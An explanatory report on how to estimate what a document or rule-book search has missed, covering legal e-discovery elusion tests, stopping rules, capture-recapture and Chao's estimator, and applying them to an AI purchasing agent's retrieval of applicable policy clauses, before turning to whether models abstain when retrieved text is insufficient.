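Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a search system that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The system, IBM's STAIRS, held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, and could search their full text for any combination of words.

The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries and sent back the results. A lawyer who wasn't satisfied could keep asking for more searching. The lawyers required at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found that share.

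Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests. The average was 20%, and only one request reached 75%.

For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so an ordinary random sample would have contained very few relevant documents. The researchers therefore sampled only parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results. The estimate left out any relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so true recall may have been lower than 20%.

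The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names involved. But people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". For another request, the researchers looked for documents on "trap correction" and found that other writers called the same system the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They gave up after more than 40 hours, with no reason to think they had found every name.

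A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so searchers narrowed their queries by requiring more words, which made them miss more of the relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's illustration, the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a useful word, and the word appears in 70% of the relevant documents, which gives an expected recall of 42%. For a second word, the figures are 50% and 60%. A query that requires both words has an expected recall of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. The calculation treats the words as independent, so it exaggerates the loss when the words tend to occur together.

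The lawyers had little reason to suspect any of this. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they never saw the ones they had missed. They were very consistent at recognising relevant documents, but this didn't help them estimate how many others existed. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

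Search software has improved greatly since 1985 and now handles synonyms much better, but Zhang and colleagues' tests of 2026 models showed that recall can still be low.

### The elusion test

Blair and Maron's experiment took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Lawyers often rely on a much cheaper check, the elusion test:

1. When the review ends, the team sets aside the documents it has decided not to read. These form the discard pile.
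2. The team draws a random sample from the discard pile.
3. A reviewer reads the sample and counts the relevant documents.
4. The team divides this count by the sample size to get the elusion rate. It then multiplies the rate by the size of the discard pile to estimate how many relevant documents the review missed.

Suppose a team has discarded 80,000 documents. It reads a random 1,500 of them and finds that 15 are relevant. The elusion rate is 15/1,500, or 1%, so the review missed about 800 relevant documents. If F is the number of relevant documents found, e the elusion rate and D the size of the discard pile, then:

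recall = F / (F + e × D)

If the review found 8,000 relevant documents, its recall is 8,000/8,800, or 91%. If it found only 800, its recall is 800/1,600, or 50%. The elusion rate is 1% in both cases, so a low elusion rate does not by itself show that the review found most of the relevant documents.

Ahmadia and colleagues warn against the common mistake of assuming that an elusion rate of 3% means a recall of 97%. In their example, a review of a million documents discards 900,000, of which 5% are relevant. The review therefore missed 45,000 relevant documents and found 55,000, so its recall is 55%.

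When relevant documents are rare, even a useless review has a low elusion rate. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a team that discarded the entire collection unread would have an elusion rate of 1%. For the same reason, GPT-6-Astra's search for refuted claims could look very accurate, with an elusion rate of only 1.7%, even though it missed 40% of them.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

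A different random sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 relevant documents, or 20. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 15 relevant documents in 1,500, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, which means between roughly 450 and 1,310 missed documents. The effect on recall depends on how many the review found:

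| Relevant documents found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 91% | 86% to 95% |
| 800 | 50% | 38% to 64% |

Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with an even wider interval. An initial sample suggests that a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones. After the review, the team samples 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and finds 10 relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is greater because this calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact, although it is also estimated from a sample.

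Narrowing the interval can take an enormous sample. To estimate recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, a team needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

documents. Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.5 is the recall at which the estimate is least certain, and 0.05 is the margin. But recall is a share of the relevant documents, so all 385 have to be relevant. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the team would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many, as Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, point out.

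If the sample contains no relevant documents, the estimated elusion rate is zero, but the review may still have missed some. The rule of three puts the true rate at no more than about 3/n with 95% confidence, where n is the sample size. If the true rate is e, the chance of drawing n documents without a single relevant one is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n.

If the team found nothing relevant in its sample of 1,500, the elusion rate would be at most about 0.2%, or 160 of the 80,000 discarded documents. Recall would then be at least 98% if the review had found 8,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 33% if it had found only 80. Finding nothing relevant in a sample is therefore least reassuring when few relevant items exist, as in a rule book with five applicable clauses.

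### Deciding when to stop

Many legal teams use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance. In the continuous version, reviewers always read the highest-ranked documents next, and the software keeps learning. Relevant documents become rarer as the review goes on, so the team needs a rule for when to stop. Yang and colleagues divide such rules into three types: sample-based, interventional and heuristic.

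A sample-based rule tests the review against a random sample that people have already judged. In one version, the Target method, people read random documents until they find ten relevant ones, then hide these from the software. The review stops once it has found all ten again. If it had found only 74% of the relevant documents, the chance that these included all ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Finding all ten therefore gives about 95% confidence that recall, the share of relevant documents found, is at least 74%.

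*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) extends this method to other sample sizes and recall targets. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, a team with 14 relevant documents in its sample must find all 14 before it stops. With 30, it can stop after finding 28. A larger sample costs more to prepare, but it can save money overall because the team no longer has to continue until it finds every relevant document in the sample. In one of the paper's simulated reviews, the most expensive of 100 runs cost 14 times as much with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

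Interventional rules change how the team selects documents, so that the review itself produces an estimate of recall. For example, the team might stop following the software's ranking and read the remaining documents in random order. This makes the search less efficient, and many commercial products don't let users change the selection method.

Heuristic rules use only patterns that appear during the review. O'Halloran's team stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. A rule like this takes little work to apply and makes economic sense, since each further relevant document takes more reading to find. But it has no direct connection to recall. The last batches may contain few relevant documents because the software learned to recognise one kind and kept ranking another too low. Some heuristic rules are also rather arbitrary. One stops the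 review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. Yang and colleagues trace the 2,399 to the sample size in some early elusion tests.

A stopping rule based on a sample can also be unsound. In the countdown method, the team reads a random sample of the whole collection, estimates the total number of relevant documents, and stops once it has found the desired share of that total. Lewis and colleagues call this method "seriously flawed" because it ignores chance variation in the sample.

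Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 2,000 relevant ones, and the team wants 80% recall. A random sample of 1,500 would contain 30 relevant documents on average, but roughly one sample in six would be off by at least eight. If the sample contained 22, the team would estimate a total of 1,467 and stop after finding 1,173, for a true recall of 59%. If the sample contained 38, the team would estimate a total of 2,533 and try to find 2,027 relevant documents. Because only 2,000 exist, it would read the entire collection without reaching its stopping point. With the estimate of 1,467, a team that went on to find all 2,000 documents would calculate an impossible recall of 136%.

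Even a sound test becomes unreliable if a team repeats it until it passes. In one common procedure, the team samples the discard pile and stops if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, it uses the sample to train the software, continues the review and tests again. Lewis and colleagues note that such a review is more likely to stop when a sample happens to make it look better than it is. For example, if the true elusion rate is 0.2%, a sample of 1,500 has a 5% chance of containing nothing relevant. If the rate stays the same over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such sample is 40%. The extra reviewing between tests should lower the elusion rate, but the bias remains.

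### Errors among the documents people have read

The elusion test assumes that reviewers correctly judged every document they read. If a reviewer marks a relevant document as irrelevant, an elusion sample can't include it, because the sample is drawn only from unread documents. If a reviewer marks an irrelevant document as relevant, it is counted as found, which makes recall look higher than it is.

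Stratified sampling can detect both errors. The team divides the collection into groups, called strata, and samples each one. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), an article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
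| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Estimated from the elusion test alone, recall would be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three groups, it is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The example is extreme because 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were relevant. If 5% were relevant, recall would be 66%, still ten points below the elusion estimate.

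O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two approaches in a real lawsuit over the accounting practices of a failed Irish insurance company. Ten experienced barristers used two tools to review a collection of 169,000 documents for ten topics. One tool came from a leading e-discovery provider, and two of the researchers, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, had developed the other. For the stratified test, the researchers grouped documents by which tool had found them and how the barristers had marked them. An independent assessor then judged documents from the 11 groups without knowing the barristers' decisions.

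The researchers also ran elusion tests on the provider's tool, first with the original reviewers and then with an independent assessor reading the same samples. For the six topics with a stratified test, the estimates of the tool's recall were:

| Topic | Stratified test | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
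| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave a higher figure than the stratified test on five topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points, and a lower one on topic 4. The researchers conclude that lawyers should stop using the elusion test to validate reviews. Grossman and Cormack had an interest in the comparison between the tools, which their own tool won, but the flaw in the elusion test comes from its arithmetic, whichever tool is better. The stratified estimates are also inexact, since they depend on samples and on one person's judgment.

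O'Halloran and colleagues also suspect that the original reviewers were biased. These reviewers often know that the review is almost over and that the sample comes from documents that should be irrelevant, so they may expect to find nothing and read less carefully. Topic 9 fits this explanation. If the sample had the typical size of 2,395, the original reviewers marked only one or two documents as relevant, while the independent assessor marked about 24. But on topic 7, the independent assessor found far fewer relevant documents than the original reviewers did. Of the ten topics, the independent assessor's judgments gave a higher recall on six and a lower one on three. The bias is plausible, but these results don't show a consistent effect. They show more clearly that an estimate can change a lot when a few judgments in a sample stand for thousands of documents.

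Hiding where the documents came from removes the reason for this bias, and Blair and Maron already did this in 1985. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without seeing the earlier decisions. They can then correct genuine mistakes among the disagreements, as long as the team logs every change. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review. Such independence is rare in litigation, where teams often use the same decisions to train the software, determine when to stop the review and measure how well it did.

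Some US courts now require more than an elusion test. ACEDS reports that judges in two lawsuits, one over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and one over the price of insulin, rejected proposals to rely on elusion samples alone. Both judges ordered the parties to sample documents that reviewers had marked relevant, documents they had marked irrelevant, and documents they had not read. This design dates from a 2018 case about the price of chicken.

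### Validating reviews by generative AI

Some legal teams now use a language model to judge whether each document is relevant, based on written instructions. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter. Overall, the tool had a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%, though the results varied with the type of document. Its results were more mixed when labeling documents by issue.

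These figures measure the tool against human reviewers, so a recall of 89% means that it found 89% of the documents that people had marked as relevant. A relevant document that both the people and the tool missed would not count as a miss. If the tool found a relevant document that the people had missed, it would count as a false alarm and lower the tool's precision.

Keeling and others addressed part of this problem in a second study, which the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. Cameron's independent critique, *Gen AI TAR* (2026), describes the design. The researchers ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. In one, aiR for Review classified the documents, and in the other, 24 people worked with software that learned from their decisions. An expert who had not seen either review's decisions then judged a random sample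 of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and marked 73 as relevant.

Judged against the expert's decisions, recall was 88% for the AI review and 64% for the human review. The AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the human team, but it flagged more irrelevant documents. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 95% intervals for recall are wide, at about 78% to 93% for the AI review and 53% to 74% for the human review.

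The human team had estimated its own recall at 100%, because its elusion test found nothing relevant in a sample from the discard pile. According to the researchers, quoted by ACEDS, the test couldn't detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The software also learned from these mistakes. The 64% therefore reflects the whole process, including the reviewers, and isn't a general measure of this kind of software.

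An elusion test misses less when a language model classifies every document, because everything the model wrongly rejects is in the discard pile, where a random sample can find it. But if people then check the documents the model has flagged and wrongly remove some, the test can miss those errors. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend a final random sample from the whole collection, after people have made their changes.

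The expert's judgments were not perfect either. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the AI's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive. The researchers also didn't test whether it could have led the expert to change documents from relevant to irrelevant. A team that lets reviewers see the AI's explanations while they judge its work could therefore overestimate the AI's accuracy.

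Ahmadia and colleagues propose measuring an AI review before it begins as well as after it ends. Three of the five work for Relativity, the company that sells aiR for Review, but the procedure does not depend on its product:

1. Subject experts write the instructions and refine them on a small, varied set of documents.
2. Reviewers judge a fresh random sample from the whole collection. The team compares their judgments with the model's and calculates recall, precision and elusion, with confidence intervals.
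3. If the results meet the targets that the team set in advance, the model classifies the whole collection. If not, the team revises the instructions and tests again.

The person who writes the instructions should not see the sample, since they could tailor the instructions to it. A team that revises and retests several times also needs to guard against the bias from repeating a test until it passes.

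Ahmadia and colleagues suggest sampling about 1,000 documents, provided that enough of the collection is relevant. If 10% is relevant, the sample would contain about 100 relevant documents, and the margin of error on recall could be as large as 10 percentage points either way. If 2% is relevant, the sample would contain about 20, and the margin could exceed 20 points.

The result also applies only to the model, instructions and documents the team tested. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new test whenever the team edits the instructions, the supplier updates the model or the collection changes substantially.

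## Estimating what a search of a rule book has missed

The methods lawyers use to estimate recall work best on collections with hundreds or thousands of relevant documents, but in the wellness case only one applicable clause is left to find among the 1,180 the agent hasn't read.

Suppose the agent checks its search by reading a random sample of the 1,180 unread clauses. A sample of 100 has an 8.5% chance of including the legal sign-off clause. For a 95% chance, the agent would have to read 1,121 clauses, and reading the remaining 59 would take little extra work. Sampling would still be weak if the search had missed three clauses instead of one. A sample of 100 would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would require reading about 745 clauses.

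Even if none of the 100 applied, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 35 applicable clauses in the pile.

The agent would do better to read further down its search results. If the governing rule typically ranks around 120th, as Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein's results suggest, reading 100 more clauses in ranked order would find it roughly half the time. But the agent can't use those clauses to estimate how many applicable clauses remain, because they are not a random sample.

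### Auditing many past actions

Sampling works much better when the company samples actions instead of clauses:

1. It draws 300 past actions at random, for example from last year's purchases.
2. For each action, a reviewer goes through all 1,200 clauses and lists those that apply, without seeing what the agent retrieved.
3. The company compares each list with the clauses in the agent's log.
4. It counts the actions for which the agent missed at least one applicable clause.

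If the agent missed a clause in 18 of the 300 actions, the miss rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9%. Auditing four times as many actions would roughly halve the interval's width. If the audit found no misses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

This rate can look much worse than the agent's recall. Suppose five clauses applied to each purchase, 1,500 in all, and the agent missed 20 of them across the 18 purchases. Its recall would be 98.7%, yet it would have missed at least one applicable clause in 6% of its purchases.

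The audit estimates a miss rate for a kind of action, so the company can't use it to determine whether the agent has missed a rule in the next renewal. The rate also depends on how the company defines the kind. Suppose 240 of the 300 purchases were routine reorders and 60 were contracts for new kinds of service, and the agent missed a rule in 2 of the reorders and 16 of the contracts. The miss rates would be about 1% and 27%, and the overall figure of 6% would describe neither group. Splitting the sample also makes the estimates less precise, and the interval for the 60 contracts runs from 17% to 39%.

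The reviewer also makes mistakes. The audit takes 360,000 judgments, so the company would probably use a language model. If the model wrongly flagged one clause in a thousand, it would produce about 360 false alarms, and people would have to check every flag to find the real misses. If it recognised only 80% of the missed clauses, which is about the recall of the cheap model Zhang and colleagues used to read whole collections, a count of 18 would imply a true rate of around 7.5%.

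### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture takes less work. It estimates the total number of items from the overlap between two searches. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to 1896, when Petersen estimated how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and apply it to researchers' searches for papers.

Suppose one search finds n₁ applicable rules, another finds n₂, and m rules appear in both. If the searches are independent, the second search's finds act as a sample of all the applicable rules. The share of them that the first search also found, m/n₂, is then an estimate of the first search's recall. Dividing n₁ by this recall gives the estimated total:

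N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here are two possible results for the wellness agent, whose searches find four and three applicable clauses:

| | Two clauses in common | Three clauses in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different clauses found | 5 | 4 |
| Estimated total | 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 | 4 × 3 / 3 = 4 |
| Estimated number missed | 1 | 0 |
| True number missed | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the two searches have found everything, but the estimate leads the agent to look for a sixth clause that doesn't exist. The second case is more dangerous because the searches' agreement makes the results look complete, even though both missed the sign-off clause. They may have missed it because both compared its wording with the order's.

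Part of the problem is that the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp warn that the simple formula is misleading when one search finds nothing the other missed, as in the second case. For two searches that each try to find everything, they estimate the number missed as (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1)/m. This gives 3 missed clauses in the first case, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and 0.7 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One of their real examples is a medical review in which two people found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. The formula gives about four missed papers, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so this estimate is more precise relative to its size.

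Larger numbers don't solve the problem of shared blind spots. The method assumes that every item is equally easy to find, and Webster and Kemp note that it fails worst when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest. Suppose 100 rules apply to a large project, and each of two searches has a 90% chance of finding any of the 80 easy rules and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each search finds 74 rules, 65 of which the other search also finds. Together they find 83 different rules and miss 17, but the method estimates a total of 84, which implies that they missed only one.

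In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on a related problem, counting an agent's actions when its logs are incomplete. Programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run. Two logs recorded the actions, and a third record showed the state of the data at the end. Theodoro shut down the software for 15 to 45 seconds while it was delivering the logs, so both logs lost entries at the same time.

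Comparing the logs with the final state of the data gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. Comparing only the two logs with each other gave an interval that contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions.

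The final state worked as a second list because it missed different actions than the logs did. It didn't show actions that the agent had later undone, but an outage didn't affect it. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, yet the intervals barely widened. Theodoro concludes that people have to judge whether the method is safe by examining how the records are made, because they can't tell from the estimate that it has failed.

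For the wellness company, two queries to the same embedding model are likely to miss the same rules. A better pair would be a similarity search and a person who picks chapters from the table of contents. Even these could both miss the sign-off clause if the person didn't know that wellness apps hold health data.

Running the same model again is an especially weak second search. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had models look for flaws in program code and compared the results with a list produced by its own scanner. One configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found all the listed flaws in 10 of 17 categories and none in four others. Comparing repeated runs would not reveal the flaws missed in those four categories. Because the list came from the scanner, some apparent misses may not be real flaws.

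False matches can also make the estimate too high. If the wellness agent's first search wrongly counted one extra clause as applicable, n₁ would rise to five while m stayed at two, and the estimated total would rise from 6 to 7.5. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a text search for links between the proof's files with a list of links from the compiled files, which they treated as complete. About 18% of the text search's matches were false, and the estimated number of links was 1.22 times the true number. When one list is complete, the ratio of the estimated total to the true total is always one divided by the other search's precision, apart from small-sample corrections.

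The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers applied two models to the same searches to estimate the number of missing articles. The estimates were 82 and 127 for the first review, and 140 and 188 for the second.

Finally, an agent may carry out the method incorrectly. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was instructed to estimate the number of unique, high-value documents in several sources from the overlap between them. The agent instead assumed a size for each source, and its total was about a tenth of the true number, 1,505. Its estimate improved in a second run, after it received feedback to measure the overlap.

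### Chao's estimator

With more than two searches, the company can use an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987. It needs only the number of rules that exactly one search found, f₁, and the number that exactly two searches found, f₂. The estimated number that no search found is:

f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

If many rules turned up only once, the search probably missed others, but it likely missed few if most rules turned up repeatedly.

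The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Suppose N rules apply and each turns up λ times on average. The expected numbers of rules found zero, one and two times are Ne^(−λ), Nλe^(−λ) and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some rules are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the expected number of missed rules.

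*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses the estimator to decide when people can stop reading documents. The system has five members, which take turns proposing a document for a person to judge. Four are programs that learn from reviewers' decisions, each using a different algorithm, and the fifth picks documents at random. The system records which members proposed each relevant document.

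In one example, 120 of 2,481 documents were relevant. After 500 decisions, the system had found 92 of them, 40 through only one member and 33 through exactly two. The estimated number missing was 40²/(2 × 33), or about 24, which gave an estimated total of 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

The researchers then simulated reviews of 94 collections, 30 times each. The cautious version stopped when the number found reached 95% of the upper end of the interval, and the other version stopped at 95% of the estimate. They also tested AutoStop, which estimates the total by sampling documents with known probabilities, and the Budget method, a heuristic that doesn't estimate the total.

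| Stopping rule | Documents read | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, upper end of interval | 40% | 95.9% | 70% |
| Chao, estimate itself | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| AutoStop, upper end of interval | 74% | 98.2% | 89% |
| Budget method | 35% | 97.0% | 76% |

The cautious version reached its target on average but fell short in 30% of runs. If the intervals were accurate, their upper ends would be too low only about 2.5% of the time. Repeated testing may explain part of the difference, because the system applied the rule after every ten decisions. The Budget method did slightly better with less reading, but it gives reviewers no estimate of what is missing.

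Here too, the members may miss the same documents, although Bron and colleagues argue that they search independently because finding a document through one member doesn't change another's chance of finding it. The four learning programs all work from the same kind of word counts, so a relevant document with unusual wording could be hard for all of them to find.

The study also leaves out cases like the wellness renewal, which has only five applicable clauses. Every collection in the study had at least ten relevant documents, and the system needed five to start.

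With so few clauses, the formula easily gives zero. If five searches found four clauses in total, each at least twice, f₁ and the estimated number missing would both be zero. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample with nothing found exactly once will wrongly appear complete.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one item. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Chao's estimator to short pieces of text grouped by the words they share. The estimated total for one task was about 191 with loose grouping, but with strict grouping nearly every piece counted as new and the total seemed to have no limit. A company would have to decide, for example, whether two clauses that both require legal sign-off are one rule or two.

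More recent work on stopping rules covers methods that end a search once the evidence settles a decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) looked at 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. Their better method stopped once a confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold, for instance when a test clearly detected more than 75% of cases. It had found only 31% to 42% of the relevant studies by then, but its decisions matched those based on all the studies 93% to 97% of the time.

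This works because each study adds to an average, and one more study seldom changes it much. Rules aren't averaged, so a fifth clause that requires a lawyer still applies even though the other four permit the renewal or set conditions the agent has met.

### Writing a test case for every rule

The company can also test the search against rules it already knows. For each clause, someone writes a realistic order to which the clause applies, runs the agent's search, and checks whether the clause comes back. If the search misses 180 of 1,200 clauses, it fails on 15% of them, and the company knows which ones. It can then reword those clauses, add explanations to them, or make the agent read them before every purchase.

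Medical librarians test searches in a similar way. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters on 1,456 clinical trials that were known to be in the database and had been included in 105 published reviews. The filters found 98%, 94% and 91% of the trials. But the best filter still missed at least one trial from 19 of the reviews, and the weakest missed at least one from 48. A search that finds most of the rules in a rule book can likewise miss a relevant rule for many actions, because several rules apply to each action.

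The wording of a test case can make a clause too easy to find. Someone who writes a test order while looking at the sign-off clause may mention "health data", whereas the actual order mentioned only a wellness app. The writer should therefore use the language of real orders and include different situations for the same clause, since a search might return it for a clinic's software but not for a fitness app.

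*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections to coding agents into lasting rules. Before the system activates an automatic check for a rule, a model writes examples in which an agent follows the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. If the check still fails after three rounds of revision, the system doesn't use it. This procedure tests whether a check applies a rule correctly, and the wellness company could use it to make sure that each test case triggers its clause before testing the search.

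The company can't infer the share of its actions that are safe from the share of rules that pass, because the 180 failing clauses could cover rare events, or one of them could apply to every software contract. It would need to audit real actions to find out. After changing the clauses, it would also need to test them on new cases, since wording adjusted to pass the old cases may not help with new ones.

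### Judging every rule

If a rule book is small enough, an agent can check every clause against the action instead of searching, as Sun and colleagues' applicability check does. Making 1,200 judgments per order may be reasonable for contracts, but not for routine purchases such as a box of pens.

Asking a model to read the entire rule book once and list everything that applies may produce a list that is too short. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested this with program files containing one to nine security flaws. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with a single flaw but only 46% in files with nine. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 70% to 15%. Almost everything the models reported was correct, so they seem to have stopped too early. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) reports the same pattern in a benchmark of 20,000 files. The models in the first test are old, and rules may differ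 from code flaws, but asking about each clause separately keeps a model from stopping early.

Judging each clause separately still allows errors. If a model recognises each applicable clause 95% of the time, independently, it will recognise all five in only 77% of orders like this one. It may also misjudge a condition in every similar case. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for each of 823 mandatory rules on software contributions. Each check begins with a condition that decides whether the rule applies, and records "inapplicable" separately from "pass". If the condition is too narrow, the check misses violations, so the benchmark's creators reviewed the conditions separately.

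A list of checks may also be shorter than the rule book. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a checker for simulated customer service that covers 16 clauses of one policy and 11 of another. A judge model that compared actions with the full policies flagged 14 actions that the checker had passed, under clauses missing from the checker. For example, one agent had changed a booking's origin or destination. Before a company judges each rule on its list, it should check that the list includes every clause of the rule book.

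The volunteers who tidied the Riemann hypothesis proof made a similar mistake when they deleted parts that no other file seemed to use. Takamatsu and colleagues found that 96.5% of such parts were used within their own file. One volunteer had also searched inside the files before removing eight parts, but the search missed a name that came after a dot. The deletion broke the proof's build, and a correction three minutes later restored six of the parts. The researchers compiled an index of all uses, which covered 47,780 of 47,885 modules. The index avoids the errors of text search, but it omits some kinds of reference and the remaining 105 modules.

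### Norms that nobody wrote down

None of these methods can find a norm that isn't in the rule book, such as an unwritten expectation that lawyers see contracts involving health data. It won't be in the sample or in the overlap between searches, and nobody can write a test case from a clause that doesn't exist. Judging all 1,200 clauses won't reveal it, and neither will a statistical correction. Takamatsu and colleagues make the same point about a search that leaves out an entire kind of link. No adjustment to the observed counts can recover the missing links, so someone has to look for them directly.

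One way to look for missed rules is to start from the actions an agent can take. *SOCpilot* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in responding to cyberattacks, lists every action the system can propose and the rules that govern it. The entry for resetting administrators' credentials is "No policy rule". The organisation may intend this, but the list lets a security manager notice the gap and decide whether a rule is needed. A purchasing company could make a similar list of the kinds of contract its agent can sign.

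Corrections from staff can also reveal missed norms. If a lawyer objects to a renewal and no clause supports the objection, the company has probably found an unwritten norm. It could also collect objections during the audit of 300 past actions by asking lawyers, before they see any clauses, what they would have required in each case. The lawyers would recognise some norms only when they saw an action that broke them, and would still miss any that the 300 actions didn't bring to mind.

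## Whether models abstain when retrieved text is insufficient

An audit can show a company how often its agent misses a clause. But when handling a particular renewal, the agent must judge from the retrieved text alone whether it has enough to act on. Researchers have studied a similar judgment in question answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt for it to answer from. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should usually abstain.

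### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the present framing of the problem in *Sufficient Context*. They ask whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, while earlier work had mostly asked whether the passages were relevant. They define a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

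*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses an example to distinguish relevant text from sufficient text. The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't include the laboratory's name. A passage placing the room at CERN is sufficient.

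The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it at runtime. Context can also be sufficient but wrong. For example, a passage that placed room 404 at the wrong laboratory would still count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues took 115 difficult questions, each paired with a text, and labelled by hand whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. They then tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. A simpler method, which checked whether the known correct answer appeared in the text, matched 81%. So a model can recognise insufficient text fairly well when that is its only task.

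Models did much worse when they had to answer the question. Joren and colleagues compared how often three of them abstained with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without text | Abstained with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

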